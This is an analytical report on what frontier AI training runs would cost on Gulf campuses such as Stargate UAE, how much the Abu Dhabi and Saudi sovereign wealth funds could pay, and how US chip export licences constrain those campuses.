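If all $150 billion of a new campus lost value at this rate, a 100-day run would cost $12.7 billion, more than the $10.3 billion from the simpler formula, because new hardware loses value fastest. Plausible rates of 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year give costs of $9.2 billion to $16.1 billion. The rate mattered less for the models in the study, changing their average cost by 15% or less, because many of them ran on older chips. Faster depreciation makes a run use up a larger share of an older chip's value, but it also leaves the chip worth less when the run begins.

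The amortised method may underestimate costs. Meta reported costs of about $2 million for OPT-175B, while the method gives $0.7 million. For BLOOM, a model from a research collaboration, the method gives about $0.8 million, compared with roughly $1.2 million based on the project's budget. If the method underestimates the full-campus run by the same factor as OPT-175B, the run would cost about $30 billion.

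A tenant would pay rent, which includes the owner's profit. Cottier and colleagues found that costs based on public rental prices were about twice those from the amortised method. A 100-day run on 5 GW would also cost about $30 billion at $2 an hour for the work of one H100 chip, assuming the computing power per megawatt that Epoch AI expects in Stargate UAE's first buildings. Newer chips do the same work more cheaply, so the real rent would probably be lower than $30 billion, which is itself only a tenth of the ceiling.

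### What recent runs cost and how long they last

The most expensive training runs with public estimates, those for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, cost roughly $400 million to $500 million each. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could already support a run of that size. A run using the entire 5 GW campus for 100 days would cost about twenty times as much as Grok 4's. If the cost of the most expensive run kept doubling every year, it would reach that amount in late 2029. Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew faster from 2016 to 2023, by 2.4 times a year, and at that rate the date would be the end of 2028. They also projected that the run using the most power would draw 1 GW during 2028, when Stargate UAE could be complete.

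Company accounts are more recent, but they combine final runs with other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The estimates for the Chinese companies have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models.

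These shares give a rough idea of what Anthropic may be spending on final training runs. Epoch AI puts the company's research computing bill for 2025 at $4.1 billion. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. If between 10% and 23% of that $5.93 billion paid for final runs, those runs cost a total of $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion. A single run costing over $1 billion in 2026 is therefore plausible, but the published figures do not establish it.

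Total budgets set a firmer upper limit on the cost of a training run. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even if it put all of that into a single run, the cost would be a sixth of the ceiling.

Longer training runs are unlikely to close the gap. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can achieve more in less time.

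A short calculation reproduces this limit. Epoch AI assumes that each year training methods become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. A day of computing therefore becomes about 4.05 times as productive after a year's wait. If a developer starts a run T years before a fixed finishing date, the run's total output is proportional to T ÷ 4.05^T. This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.71 years or 8.6 months.

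Epoch AI's 90% range for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and its central estimate for when the largest runs will reach it is May 2027. After that, developers would need more chips or several linked sites to keep scaling up their runs at the same pace, which would make very large campuses more useful. But even a 14-month run on the whole Abu Dhabi campus would cost about $44 billion, or a seventh of the ceiling.

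### The case for counting the whole campus

A government or company that builds a campus solely to train one model has to commit the full capital cost before it knows whether the model will work. Nobody could have trained GPT-4 with only $40 million, because someone first had to buy $800 million of hardware. Counting only the share of the capital cost that corresponds to the length of the run therefore leaves out most of the money the builder is risking.

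The ceiling is based on what governments spent on whole programmes, so it should arguably apply to the whole cost of an AI programme. Cotra's figure of 1.7% of GDP for the Manhattan Project, for example, is the project's total cost, with no deduction for plants that kept working after the war.

Long leases can expose a tenant in the same way. Anthropic owes about $161.2 billion in rent under its five-year chip leases, according to Tom's Hardware, and cannot cancel them unless the supplier defaults. A company that signed such a lease in Abu Dhabi would owe several years' rent even if it needed the machines for only 100 days.

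At $30 billion per gigawatt, a campus would reach the ceiling at 10 GW if the whole purchase price counts, but at about 150 GW if only the amortised cost of a 100-day run counts. The planned 5 GW campus is below the ceiling either way.

The argument for counting the full price is weaker if the machines have other uses. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic could pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion by 2029. A campus owner whose model fails could also rent out its machines, and would lose only the difference between their capital cost and the later income from them. That loss could still be large, because a costly failure might make other developers cut their spending just as the owner needed new tenants.

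The amortised cost is the figure to compare with Cotra's ceiling as written, because it counts only what one run uses. The purchase price better shows who can afford to build and how much they could lose. For example, Berg and Ho's national project would buy about $586 billion of hardware over three years, but the amortised cost of its 100-day run would be about $40 billion, or 0.13% of US GDP.

### How much of the campus one run would get

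A developer that also serves users and runs experiments can rarely use all its chips for one training run. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, or two-fifths of the roughly 500,000 he thought OpenAI had at the time.

The spending data suggest a similar share. In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill, and about two-thirds went on training, research and internal use. If 10% to 23% of that two-thirds paid for final runs, those runs would use roughly 7% to 15% of a year's computing, enough for one 100-day run on about a quarter to a little over half of the machines. A run in Abu Dhabi that used the same share of a year's computing would cost between $2.5 billion and $5.7 billion.

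Anthropic treats its computing as a single resource for all its work, so it can move machines from serving customers to training. But it also says customers want more computing than it can supply, so each machine it moves to training costs it revenue.

The share would be smaller still if several tenants split a campus. If five companies each rented 1 GW in Abu Dhabi, the largest 100-day run that any one of them could carry out there would cost about $2.1 billion. A mixed group of tenants is likely if the owner rents to whoever will pay, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Any of these developers could combine its part of the campus with machines elsewhere, as Pilz and colleagues expect developers to do when power runs short. This would allow a more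 expensive run, but part of the spending would be outside the Gulf.

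## How much the Gulf sovereign wealth funds could pay

Abu Dhabi's main state funds hold about $1.8 trillion, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) holds about $907 billion. Each total is more than $310 billion, or 1% of US GDP. But much of this wealth is in companies, property and infrastructure that the funds could not sell quickly, and they have other projects to fund with the rest. On rough assumptions, Abu Dhabi could put about $55 billion a year into AI without eroding its savings, while PIF has almost nothing to spare in an ordinary year.

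### The funds and who controls them

Universal Asset Owners' *Abu Dhabi's Three Sovereign Funds* (2026) compares the Abu Dhabi government's three main funds. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) invests the emirate's savings abroad. Mubadala buys and builds companies in the UAE and elsewhere. L'imad, a newer holding company, took over ADQ in January 2026 and with it many of the emirate's core businesses.

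| Fund | Assets | Basis of the figure | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADIA | About $1,128 billion | Global SWF estimate, November 2026 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed (chairman), Sheikh Hamed bin Zayed (managing director) |
| Mubadala | $385 billion | The fund's own results, end of 2025 | Khaldoon Al Mubarak (chief executive) |
| L'imad, including ADQ | About $300 billion | Global SWF estimate, November 2026 | Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, crown prince of Abu Dhabi (chairman) |
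| PIF | $907 billion | The fund's own results, end of 2025 | Mohammed bin Salman, crown prince of Saudi Arabia (chairman) |

ADIA doesn't publish its total assets, so the largest number in the table is an estimate by Global SWF, a firm that tracks state funds. The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs oversees all three Abu Dhabi funds and the state oil company, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi consolidates L’IMAD Holding, ADQ to create sovereign investment powerhouse* (2026).

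MGX, the emirate's specialist AI investor, is a separate vehicle. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both MGX and ADIA. Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, so adding its assets to the total would probably count some of the same money twice.

Qatar and Kuwait also own very large funds, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Kuwait Investment Authority. Neither country hosts the campuses discussed here, and the war has hurt both more than the UAE or Saudi Arabia. Even so, the IMF expects Kuwait to run a current account surplus of 18.3% of GDP in 2026, down from 22.7%, and Qatar to run one of 7.1%, down from 16.4%, according to EnterpriseAM. Their money could help finance a campus in a neighbouring state if the two governments agreed to invest it there.

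### Why assets overstate spending power

L'imad's assets are probably the hardest to turn into cash. They include Etihad Airways, the Abu Dhabi stock exchange, the power and water company TAQA and the company that owns the Barakah nuclear plant. Abu Dhabi could sell shares in these businesses, but L'imad has lately been buying more. It raised its stake in TAQA from 98% to 100% and offered to buy the rest of the ports company.

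Mubadala could raise more money by selling assets, though not quickly. Private investments make up 42% of its portfolio, and property and infrastructure another 17%, according to Newswav's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Mubadala's assets jump 17% in 2025*. Public investments, which are the easiest to sell, account for 20%, or about $77 billion.

PIF held 76% of its assets in Saudi Arabia in 2025, 20% abroad and 4% in its treasury, according to The National's *Saudi wealth fund PIF’s profit doubles on higher revenue* (2026). Arab News' *Public Investment Fund revenue rises 9% to $120bn* puts the domestic share at 80%, perhaps because it includes the treasury, and reports that 55% of the portfolio is in alternative assets, which usually include property, infrastructure and private companies. PIF's domestic holdings include large stakes in the mining company Maaden and the country's biggest bank, and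 selling much of either would lower its price on the Riyadh exchange. PIF could easily sell its US-listed shares, but these had fallen to $12.9 billion, according to Arab News' *Saudi Public Investment Fund cuts US equity holdings to $12.9bn*.

News reports sometimes put PIF's assets at $1.2 trillion. That figure comes from its consolidated accounts, which include everything its subsidiaries own, including its banks' assets. After liabilities, the group's equity was $701 billion at the end of 2025, according to MEED's *PIF’s 2025 results back 2026-30 strategy shift* (2026). Market losses on shares and similar holdings reduced that equity by about $30 billion during the year, as much as the reported price of Stargate UAE.

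ADIA is much more liquid. ADIA's *An evolving strategy for a complex world* gives a minimum and a maximum share for each type of asset. The minimums for listed shares, government bonds and corporate credit add up to 49% of the portfolio, or about $550 billion. The fund could sell most of this within months. Cash can range from 0% to 5% of the portfolio, or at most $56 billion.

Part of this wealth also serves as insurance. ADIA has to make money available to the government when needed, and keeps enough liquid assets to do so, according to its *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025). Saudi Arabia holds separate foreign reserves to support its currency's peg to the dollar, and these reached $475 billion in January 2026. Spending them on chips would leave the government with less money to defend the peg when oil income fell.

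Large sales also lower the price of what a fund is selling. If ADIA sold $310 billion of securities quickly and received 5% less than the earlier market price, it would lose about $16 billion, enough to build half a gigawatt of AI campus. The shares it kept would lose value too. Spreading the sales over several years would greatly reduce these losses.

### Abu Dhabi's yearly capacity

A fund's spending power for a year is:

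yearly capacity = new state transfers + investment income + sales of liquid assets + borrowing − existing commitments

How much Abu Dhabi could pay depends mostly on how far the government would run down its savings. In an "ordinary year", ADIA pays out only what it earns above inflation, while in an "all-out year" it also sells a tenth of its portfolio.

New transfers to the funds come from government income left over after budget spending. The World Bank forecasts a UAE budget surplus of about $28 billion in 2026, which is an upper limit on these transfers. In an ordinary year, Abu Dhabi might need all of that for defence and repairs, so a cautious estimate is zero.

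ADIA has returned an average of 6.6% a year over 20 years, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi wealth fund Adia says tech remains major investment theme* (2026). On its present assets, that is about $74 billion a year. Dividends, interest and rent might provide 2.5 percentage points of this, or $28 billion, and rising asset prices the rest. If ADIA leaves another 2.5 points invested to keep up with inflation, it can sell about $18 billion of assets a year without becoming poorer in real terms.

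Mubadala received $38 billion from its investments in 2025 and spent $39 billion on new ones, both records, according to WAM's *Mubadala assets under management grow 17% to AED1.4 trillion* (2026). Because it spends about as much as it receives, it could fund a campus only by giving up something else. The all-out case assumes that it redirects about half of its new investment.

The borrowing figures have no good basis. The estimate uses $10 billion for an ordinary year and $40 billion for an all-out year. The higher figure is about what PIF and its subsidiaries added to their debts in 2025. The estimate includes nothing from L'imad in either case.

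| Item | Ordinary year | All-out year |
|---|---|---|
| New state transfers | $0 | $28 billion |
| ADIA's cash income and Mubadala's proceeds | $66 billion | $66 billion |
| ADIA's sales of liquid assets | $18 billion | $113 billion |
| Borrowing | $10 billion | $40 billion |
| Mubadala's other investments | −$39 billion | −$20 billion |
| Capacity | $55 billion | $227 billion |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the budget surplus may already include some of the funds' income. The ordinary figure also assumes that ADIA invests its real return only in AI.

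Most of Abu Dhabi's capacity to pay comes from ADIA. Without ADIA, the emirate would have about $9 billion in an ordinary year and $86 billion in an all-out one. The $9 billion is close to the $10 billion a year that Stargate UAE would cost if Emirati companies paid for everything, including chips, over three years. So Mubadala, MGX and lenders could pay for the first gigawatt, but the full campus would need ADIA's savings or foreign money unless Abu Dhabi made an all-out effort.

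ADIA could not buy a campus in Abu Dhabi under its present practice, because it does not invest in the UAE, according to its 2024 review. The government would have to withdraw the money from ADIA and give it to another company, such as Mubadala or G42. The law allows this, but such withdrawals "have occurred infrequently", according to *Abu Dhabi Investment Authority*, a profile published by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds. Withdrawing tens of billions of dollars every year for one industry would be a change of policy.

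### The Public Investment Fund's yearly capacity

The state's capital contributions to PIF fell from 645 billion riyals ($172 billion) in 2024 to 54 billion riyals ($14 billion) in 2025, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Public Investment Fund Doubles Profit to SAR65 Billion*. The fall overstates the loss of cash, because the 2024 figure probably consisted mainly of Saudi Aramco shares that the government transferred to the fund. But $14 billion would pay for less than half a gigawatt of campus capacity.

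PIF's profit more than doubled to $17.4 billion in 2025. About $12 billion of that belonged to PIF and the rest to minority shareholders in its subsidiaries. The National also reports a 4.2% decline in total shareholder return, which seems to mean that the fund lost 4.2% once changes in asset values are included. A loss of that size would explain why PIF's average return since 2017 has fallen from more than 7% a year to 5.8%.

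Debt has filled part of the gap. Borrowing by PIF and its subsidiaries rose 27% in 2025, or about $41 billion, to 725 billion riyals ($193 billion). Yasir Alsalman, the fund's finance chief, named debt markets as its main source of money for the coming period, according to Sama News' *أصول الصندوق السعودي تلامس 1.21 تريليون دولار بنهاية 2025*. He also listed sales of investments, cooperation with international banks and reinvested returns, but not state transfers.

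| Item | Ordinary year | All-out year |
|---|---|---|
| New state transfers | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Investment income | $12 billion | $12 billion |
| Sales of liquid assets | $5 billion | $31 billion |
| Borrowing | $9 billion | $41 billion |
| Existing projects | −$40 billion | −$20 billion |
| Capacity | $0 | $78 billion |

PIF raised the $9 billion in two public bond sales in the first five months of 2026. In the all-out case, the group borrows as much as it did in 2025, and PIF sells all its US-listed shares and spends half its treasury. PIF could make those sales only once, so its capacity would drop to about $47 billion in the second year.

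PIF put a little more than $199 billion into new projects in Saudi Arabia from 2021 to 2025, or about $40 billion a year. The kingdom is still building for Expo 2030 and the 2034 football World Cup, which have fixed dates. PIF will also have had to pay its share of the $55 billion purchase of the games company Electronic Arts, which its consortium completed in August 2026. Ata's *Saudi Arabia’s Public Investment Fund named world’s most active SWF in 2025* gives that share as $28.8 billion.

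PIF has good credit. S&P's first long-term rating for the fund, issued in November 2026, was A+, similar to those from Moody's and Fitch. In July PIF signed an agreement with the US Export-Import Bank for up to $15 billion of financing to help its companies buy American goods and services. If the bank allowed Humain to spend all of that on chips, the money would cover the hardware for roughly half a gigawatt. But borrowing can become difficult just when oil income is uncertain. After the war disrupted the region's capital markets, PIF did not publicly sell a foreign-currency bond until May, when it raised $7 billion.

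### Paying $310 billion at once or over five years

A single payment of $310 billion would take 27% of ADIA's estimated assets, or 34% of PIF's. It would exceed Abu Dhabi's all-out capacity of $227 billion, but ADIA could cover the difference by selling about 17% of its portfolio in the year instead of 10%. PIF could not pay that much without selling its stakes in large parts of the Saudi economy or pledging them to lenders.

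Spread over five years, the cost is $62 billion a year. Abu Dhabi's ordinary capacity would cover all but $7 billion of that, which ADIA could supply by selling another 0.6% of its assets each year. If ADIA made an all-out effort, paying out $141 billion a year and earning its usual 6.6% on the rest, it would still have about $750 billion after five years.

PIF would have great difficulty making the same payment. If it raised as much as it could for five years, it would have about $266 billion, and it would have to halve its other projects to do so. Borrowing the whole $310 billion would bring the group's debt to about $500 billion, compared with equity of $701 billion. The $310 billion is also more than one and a half times what PIF invested in all its new Saudi projects over the previous five years.

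A 100-day run on an entire $310 billion campus would use up only $21 billion of the purchase price, or 7% of Cotra's $310 billion ceiling for a single run. A run that reached the ceiling would need $4.5 trillion of equipment. The three Abu Dhabi funds and PIF own about $2.7 trillion between them, so they could not buy that much equipment even if they sold everything at full value.

### Why the funds might spend more than a company would

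A few people could decide to spend this money. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs ADIA and MGX and controls G42. In June 2026 he led the council meeting that reviewed the first-quarter performance of Abu Dhabi's biggest funds, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi reviews performance of sovereign wealth funds amid global economic shifts* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman chairs both PIF and Humain. An American company that wanted to spend a comparable share of its wealth would have to persuade its board, shareholders and lenders.

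ADIA describes a more independent process. Its managing director has sole responsibility for investment decisions, and the board doesn't normally take part in them. But the Supreme Council can issue directions to the fund on investment controls and borrowing, and the government can withdraw money. ADIA's formal independence protects its daily choices from interference, but it would do little to stop the ruling family from spending the savings on something else.

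The funds can also wait a long time for a return. ADIA judges itself by its returns over 20 and 30 years, and Mubadala stopped disclosing annual revenue and profit in 2021. Neither has to justify quarterly results to stock market investors. PIF faces more pressure over short-term results because it publishes audited accounts and depends on bondholders and rating agencies. The more it borrows for AI, the more influence its lenders will have.

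The Abu Dhabi funds hold $1.8 trillion, about 2.7 times the UAE's GDP, so a project worth a quarter of annual output would take less than a tenth of their assets. PIF's assets equal only about two-thirds of Saudi GDP, and a 6 GW campus at $30 billion per gigawatt would equal a fifth of the fund. The argument that savings let a host build more than its economy could otherwise support is therefore strong for Abu Dhabi and fairly weak for Saudi Arabia.

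### The Public Investment Fund's retreat from giant projects

PIF has already tried spending on a national scale and is now cutting back. In April 2026 its board approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 that puts financial returns and private investors ahead of rapid building. In the version published in August, PIF (2026) describes the change as a move from "building" to "optimizing" and divides its investments into three portfolios: one for developing the domestic economy, one for major Saudi companies and long-term investments abroad, and one for financial returns.

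PIF's domestic portfolio has six areas, including tourism, manufacturing, clean energy and Neom. AI is not one of them, although the fund's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, has named it a sector for strategic investment. Data centres might fit under "Advanced Manufacturing & Innovation", or Humain might belong to the portfolio for major companies. Either way, the strategy does not put AI infrastructure above the fund's other priorities.

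Neom, which Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 at a cost of $500 billion, is the best guide to what can happen to such a project. PIF invested $199 billion in all new Saudi projects from 2021 to 2025, including Neom, so its spending on Neom in those years must have been less than 40% of the announced cost. MEED reports that Neom has since cancelled several contracts for Trojena, its mountain resort, and that the Asian Winter Games will no longer take place there.

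PIF also had to write down some of its projects in 2024 because plans and cost estimates had changed. The losses came to less than 2% of its total assets, or less than about $23 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi PIF’s Assets Surge to Over SAR4.3 Trillion in 2024*. TRENDS MENA's *PIF assets reach $910 billion by 2025 end, below Vision 2030 target* reports that the fund ended 2025 with assets of about $910 billion, below its target of $1.09 trillion.

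The retreat could free money for AI that would otherwise have gone to projects such as a ski resort. MEED expects Neom to concentrate on industry around Oxagon, where DataVolt is building Humain's first 100 MW. If PIF moved half of its usual $40 billion a year to data centres, it could pay for about two-thirds of a gigawatt annually, including chips.

Humain's plans suggest that no such shift is under way. It wants outsiders to provide 70% of its capital and has sold 49% of its shares to Aramco. A shortage of money is a more likely reason than a wish to share risk and test demand, because PIF has also cut its companies' budgets and told them to draw less on the fund.

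### Other claims on Abu Dhabi's money

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, repeated the commitment in May 2026 and said the UAE had already invested a trillion dollars there, according to Khaleej Times. The new promise averages $140 billion a year, which is more than a fifth of the UAE's GDP and two and a half times Abu Dhabi's ordinary capacity.

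The pledge probably includes money that is already in the United States. ADIA keeps between 45% and 60% of its portfolio, or at least $500 billion, in North America, and Mubadala has 44% of its investments, or about $170 billion, in the United States. When the funds sell one American asset to buy another, they may count the purchase towards the pledge, and spending by private Emirati companies may count too. If the pledge had to be met entirely with new money, little would remain for a campus at home. It therefore requires less new money than it appears to, but it still makes it harder for the funds to sell American shares and bring the money home.

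Limits on risk are a more lasting obstacle. ADIA's guidelines restrict the size of each investment and the amount that can go to one region or sector. ADIA allocates 2% to 7% of its portfolio, or $23 billion to $79 billion, to all infrastructure. Even if it changed its practice and invested in the UAE, a $150 billion, 5 GW campus would cost almost twice the top of that range. PIF's share of the Electronic Arts purchase, one of the largest deals any sovereign fund has made, was only about 3% of the fund's assets.

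ADIA is already exposed to AI because a large part of its money follows stock indexes that give heavy weight to a few technology companies. Sheikh Hamed warned in the fund's 2025 report that this concentration makes markets more sensitive to those companies' earnings and capital spending. A campus would add to the same risk. If demand for AI fell, the campus would earn less rent just as the shares ADIA might sell to support it were losing value.

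The war has reduced the income that refills the funds. The National (2026) reported that the IMF's October forecast has the region's combined current account surplus shrinking from 5% of GDP to 1.3%, alongside a wider Gulf budget deficit (2.3% of GDP in 2026, up from 0.8%). The region therefore has much less foreign income left over to invest.

Oil and gas production by the Gulf exporters directly affected by the war fell from 33 million barrels a day in February to about 19 million in May. By September, crude shipments had recovered to more than 75% of their pre-war level. The IMF's Jihad Azour thinks the UAE and Saudi Arabia have enough savings and alternative export routes to absorb the shock, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia withstand regional conflict shock, says IMF* (2026). He says Kuwait and Qatar are among the worst affected because they have few export routes that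 avoid the Strait of Hormuz.

The funds are part of the savings Azour refers to, so the war also makes them more valuable as a reserve. The IMF wants governments in the region to rebuild their financial buffers. Both hosts have kept aiding other countries during the war, including Saudi support for Pakistan and extra Emirati help for Jordan. Rulers who have just needed their savings in an emergency may be less willing to spend them on machines that lose most of their value in a few years.

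### What the funds have put into AI so far

The funds have mostly bought stakes in companies, and the sums are small compared with their assets. Abu Dhabi has the wider range of investments. Mubadala backs G42 and owns parts of companies in chips, data centres and other AI infrastructure. MGX has a stake in the American Stargate venture. ADIA bought into data centres, utilities and energy companies in 2025, partly because it expected AI to increase demand for electricity, according to WAM's *جهاز أبوظبي للاستثمار يصدر تقريره السنوي لعام 2025 ويواصل ترسيخ قوة الأداء* (2026).

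Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment manager with about $115 billion, has invested in OpenAI and in CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. ADQ was one of Lunate's two main early investors, so some state money reached these companies indirectly.

The largest reported sum for the Gulf itself is $8 billion to $10 billion, which G42 was expected to spend as part of a $20 billion plan. The full $20 billion would be about 1% of the assets of Abu Dhabi's three main funds. Saudi Arabia's main vehicle for AI investment is Humain, which has put $3 billion into xAI.

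A fund can finance training without a Gulf campus by buying newly issued shares in a developer such as OpenAI or xAI, which can spend the money on computing anywhere. The developer receives nothing if the fund buys the shares from an existing investor. Humain's $3 billion would have paid for about six training runs at Grok 4's estimated cost, and equals about 1% of Cotra's ceiling.

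## US chip licences, investment conditions and foreign tenants

Even a fund that could pay for a whole campus would need US government permission to fill it with advanced AI chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the most advanced ones, and US export law controls them by performance, whatever the brand. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a controlled chip from a foreign factory stays under US rules after it is built into a server, so a Gulf buyer cannot avoid those rules by ordering complete servers from Taiwan.

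The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the chip export controls, and it now treats the UAE and Saudi Arabia differently. Since July 2026, G42 and eight American companies have been able to bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence, although G42's exemption runs out in April 2027. Saudi Arabia's Humain still has to apply for licences.

### From application to delivery

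Before July 2026, anyone sending advanced chips to the UAE needed a licence from BIS, even an American company equipping its own data centre. The process could take months and often ran late, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Licences for companies such as G42 were especially contentious, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers, according to Freifeld's (2026) Reuters report, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

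In May 2025 the United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, but in October Semafor reported that the export rules were still undefined. The first large approvals came six months after the agreement, on 19 November, when the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. According to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security would monitor compliance. The statement gives no details of these requirements, and people familiar with the approvals declined to describe them to Bloomberg (Hawkins, *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*).

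An approval for 35,000 chips fills roughly one large building. Those chips draw 70 to 100 MW at the 2 to 2.8 kW per chip in the early plans for Stargate UAE and Humain. A 5 GW campus would hold about 1.8 to 2.5 million of them, so the department would have to issue fifty to seventy approvals of that size to fill it.

Humain received its first Nvidia shipment within weeks. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the delivery on LinkedIn and said his team would have everything running before the new year, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*. A first batch had also reached the UAE by May 2026, with more to follow, according to Khaleej Times. Neither announcement included the number of chips. Humain was running a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips by September, so at least some of its chips were in use. Stargate UAE still had no operating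 power in November, so the Emirati chips were either in storage or running in another data centre.

Humain has approval for 35,000 chips. Its first cluster for xAI would take about 18,000, and the expansion it agreed with Nvidia in October 2026 would take another 27,000. The National lists the second batch as 6,000 B300s and 21,000 Vera Rubin chips. The Vera Rubin chips are more powerful and would probably count as more than one GB300 each. If Humain buys all the chips for both projects itself, it will need further approvals for at least 10,000 of them.

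### The exemption of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a group of close American partners through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS does not normally require a licence for AI chips going to that group, but it still requires one for the UAE unless the recipient is on a list of exemptions.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips | End date of exemption |
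|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | Not required | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not required | None |
| G42 and its cloud division, Core42 | Not required | 6 April 2027, unless BIS extends it |
| MGX | Required, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
| State-owned corporations and all other companies | Required, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

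A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an opinion. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The exemption for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, so Mubadala and L'imad would probably need separate approval to receive chips. They could still lend to G42, buy shares in it or pay for a building that an American tenant equips. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) states that exporters have to check the final recipient and every end user as well as the purchaser. Paying for the chips is therefore not enough to qualify for the exemption.

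The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Its summary includes a promise of access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", and officials could cite that phrase to justify slowing exports if American sites ran short of chips. But the rule includes no procedure for doing so.

G42's exemption is the weakest part of the arrangement. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again (Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April). Export control specialists have never seen such a condition and don't know how a company would meet it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). It might be enough to incorporate in an American state, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. It could also put its most sensitive parts under a separate American board.

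Emirati officials have indicated that American investors would own most of G42, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report. Bloomberg reported in September that the company had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with the rules.

Most of the cluster's chips would arrive after the deadline, because it falls about nine months before Epoch AI's central estimate for completing Stargate UAE. If G42 becomes a mostly American-owned company, Gulf investors will hold a minority of the business that leads the campus. If it stays Emirati and BIS does not renew the exemption, G42 will have to apply for licences again, while OpenAI and Oracle can still import chips for their own use. Either outcome would put more of the machines under American ownership.

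### What the UAE gave in return

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia chips and other technology, according to Reuters. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025), issued on the first approvals, lists Emirati investment in American data centres, energy systems and chip factories as part of the partnership.

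The UAE's military support helped it win better US export terms. After the war with Iran began, Emirati officials asked the White House directly for a better export status and pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major American defence partner. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the UAE had by then carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran. The July rule cites the UAE's help in the war as one reason for the change. No other Middle Eastern country, including Saudi Arabia, got the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

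In November 2026, BIS made the restrictions on Chinese customers more specific with a rule on remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to give a company headquartered in China access to controlled chips with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a measure of chips' combined speed, and the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Stargate UAE's first 200 MW should have the computing power of 253,000 H100s, so a Chinese customer could use only 0.3% of it without a licence.

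The limit also applies to chips already installed, and operators have to check who owns their customers. Operators also need a licence to train a model themselves and supply it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Gulf owner short of American tenants could not make up the shortfall with Chinese developers unless BIS agreed.

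### Whether the UAE must match its spending

The evidence for a matching ratio is the May 2025 Axios report, which suggests one dollar invested in the United States for each dollar invested in the Gulf. The Commerce Department's approval statement and the July rule do not include a ratio or make chip deliveries depend on one. A promise of roughly equal investment probably exists, but it looks more like a political understanding than a condition that BIS enforces.

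If the promise does bind, it reduces what a fixed budget can put into one Gulf site:

spending at home = total budget ÷ (1 + US dollars required for each dollar at home)

At a one-to-one ratio, half the budget goes to the United States. The table applies the formula to Abu Dhabi's estimated capacity of $55 billion in an ordinary year and a campus price of $30 billion per gigawatt.

| US dollars for each dollar at home | Left for the Gulf each year | Capacity it buys each year | Total budget for a 5 GW campus | Years to pay for 5 GW |
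|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $55 billion | 1.8 GW | $150 billion | 2.7 |
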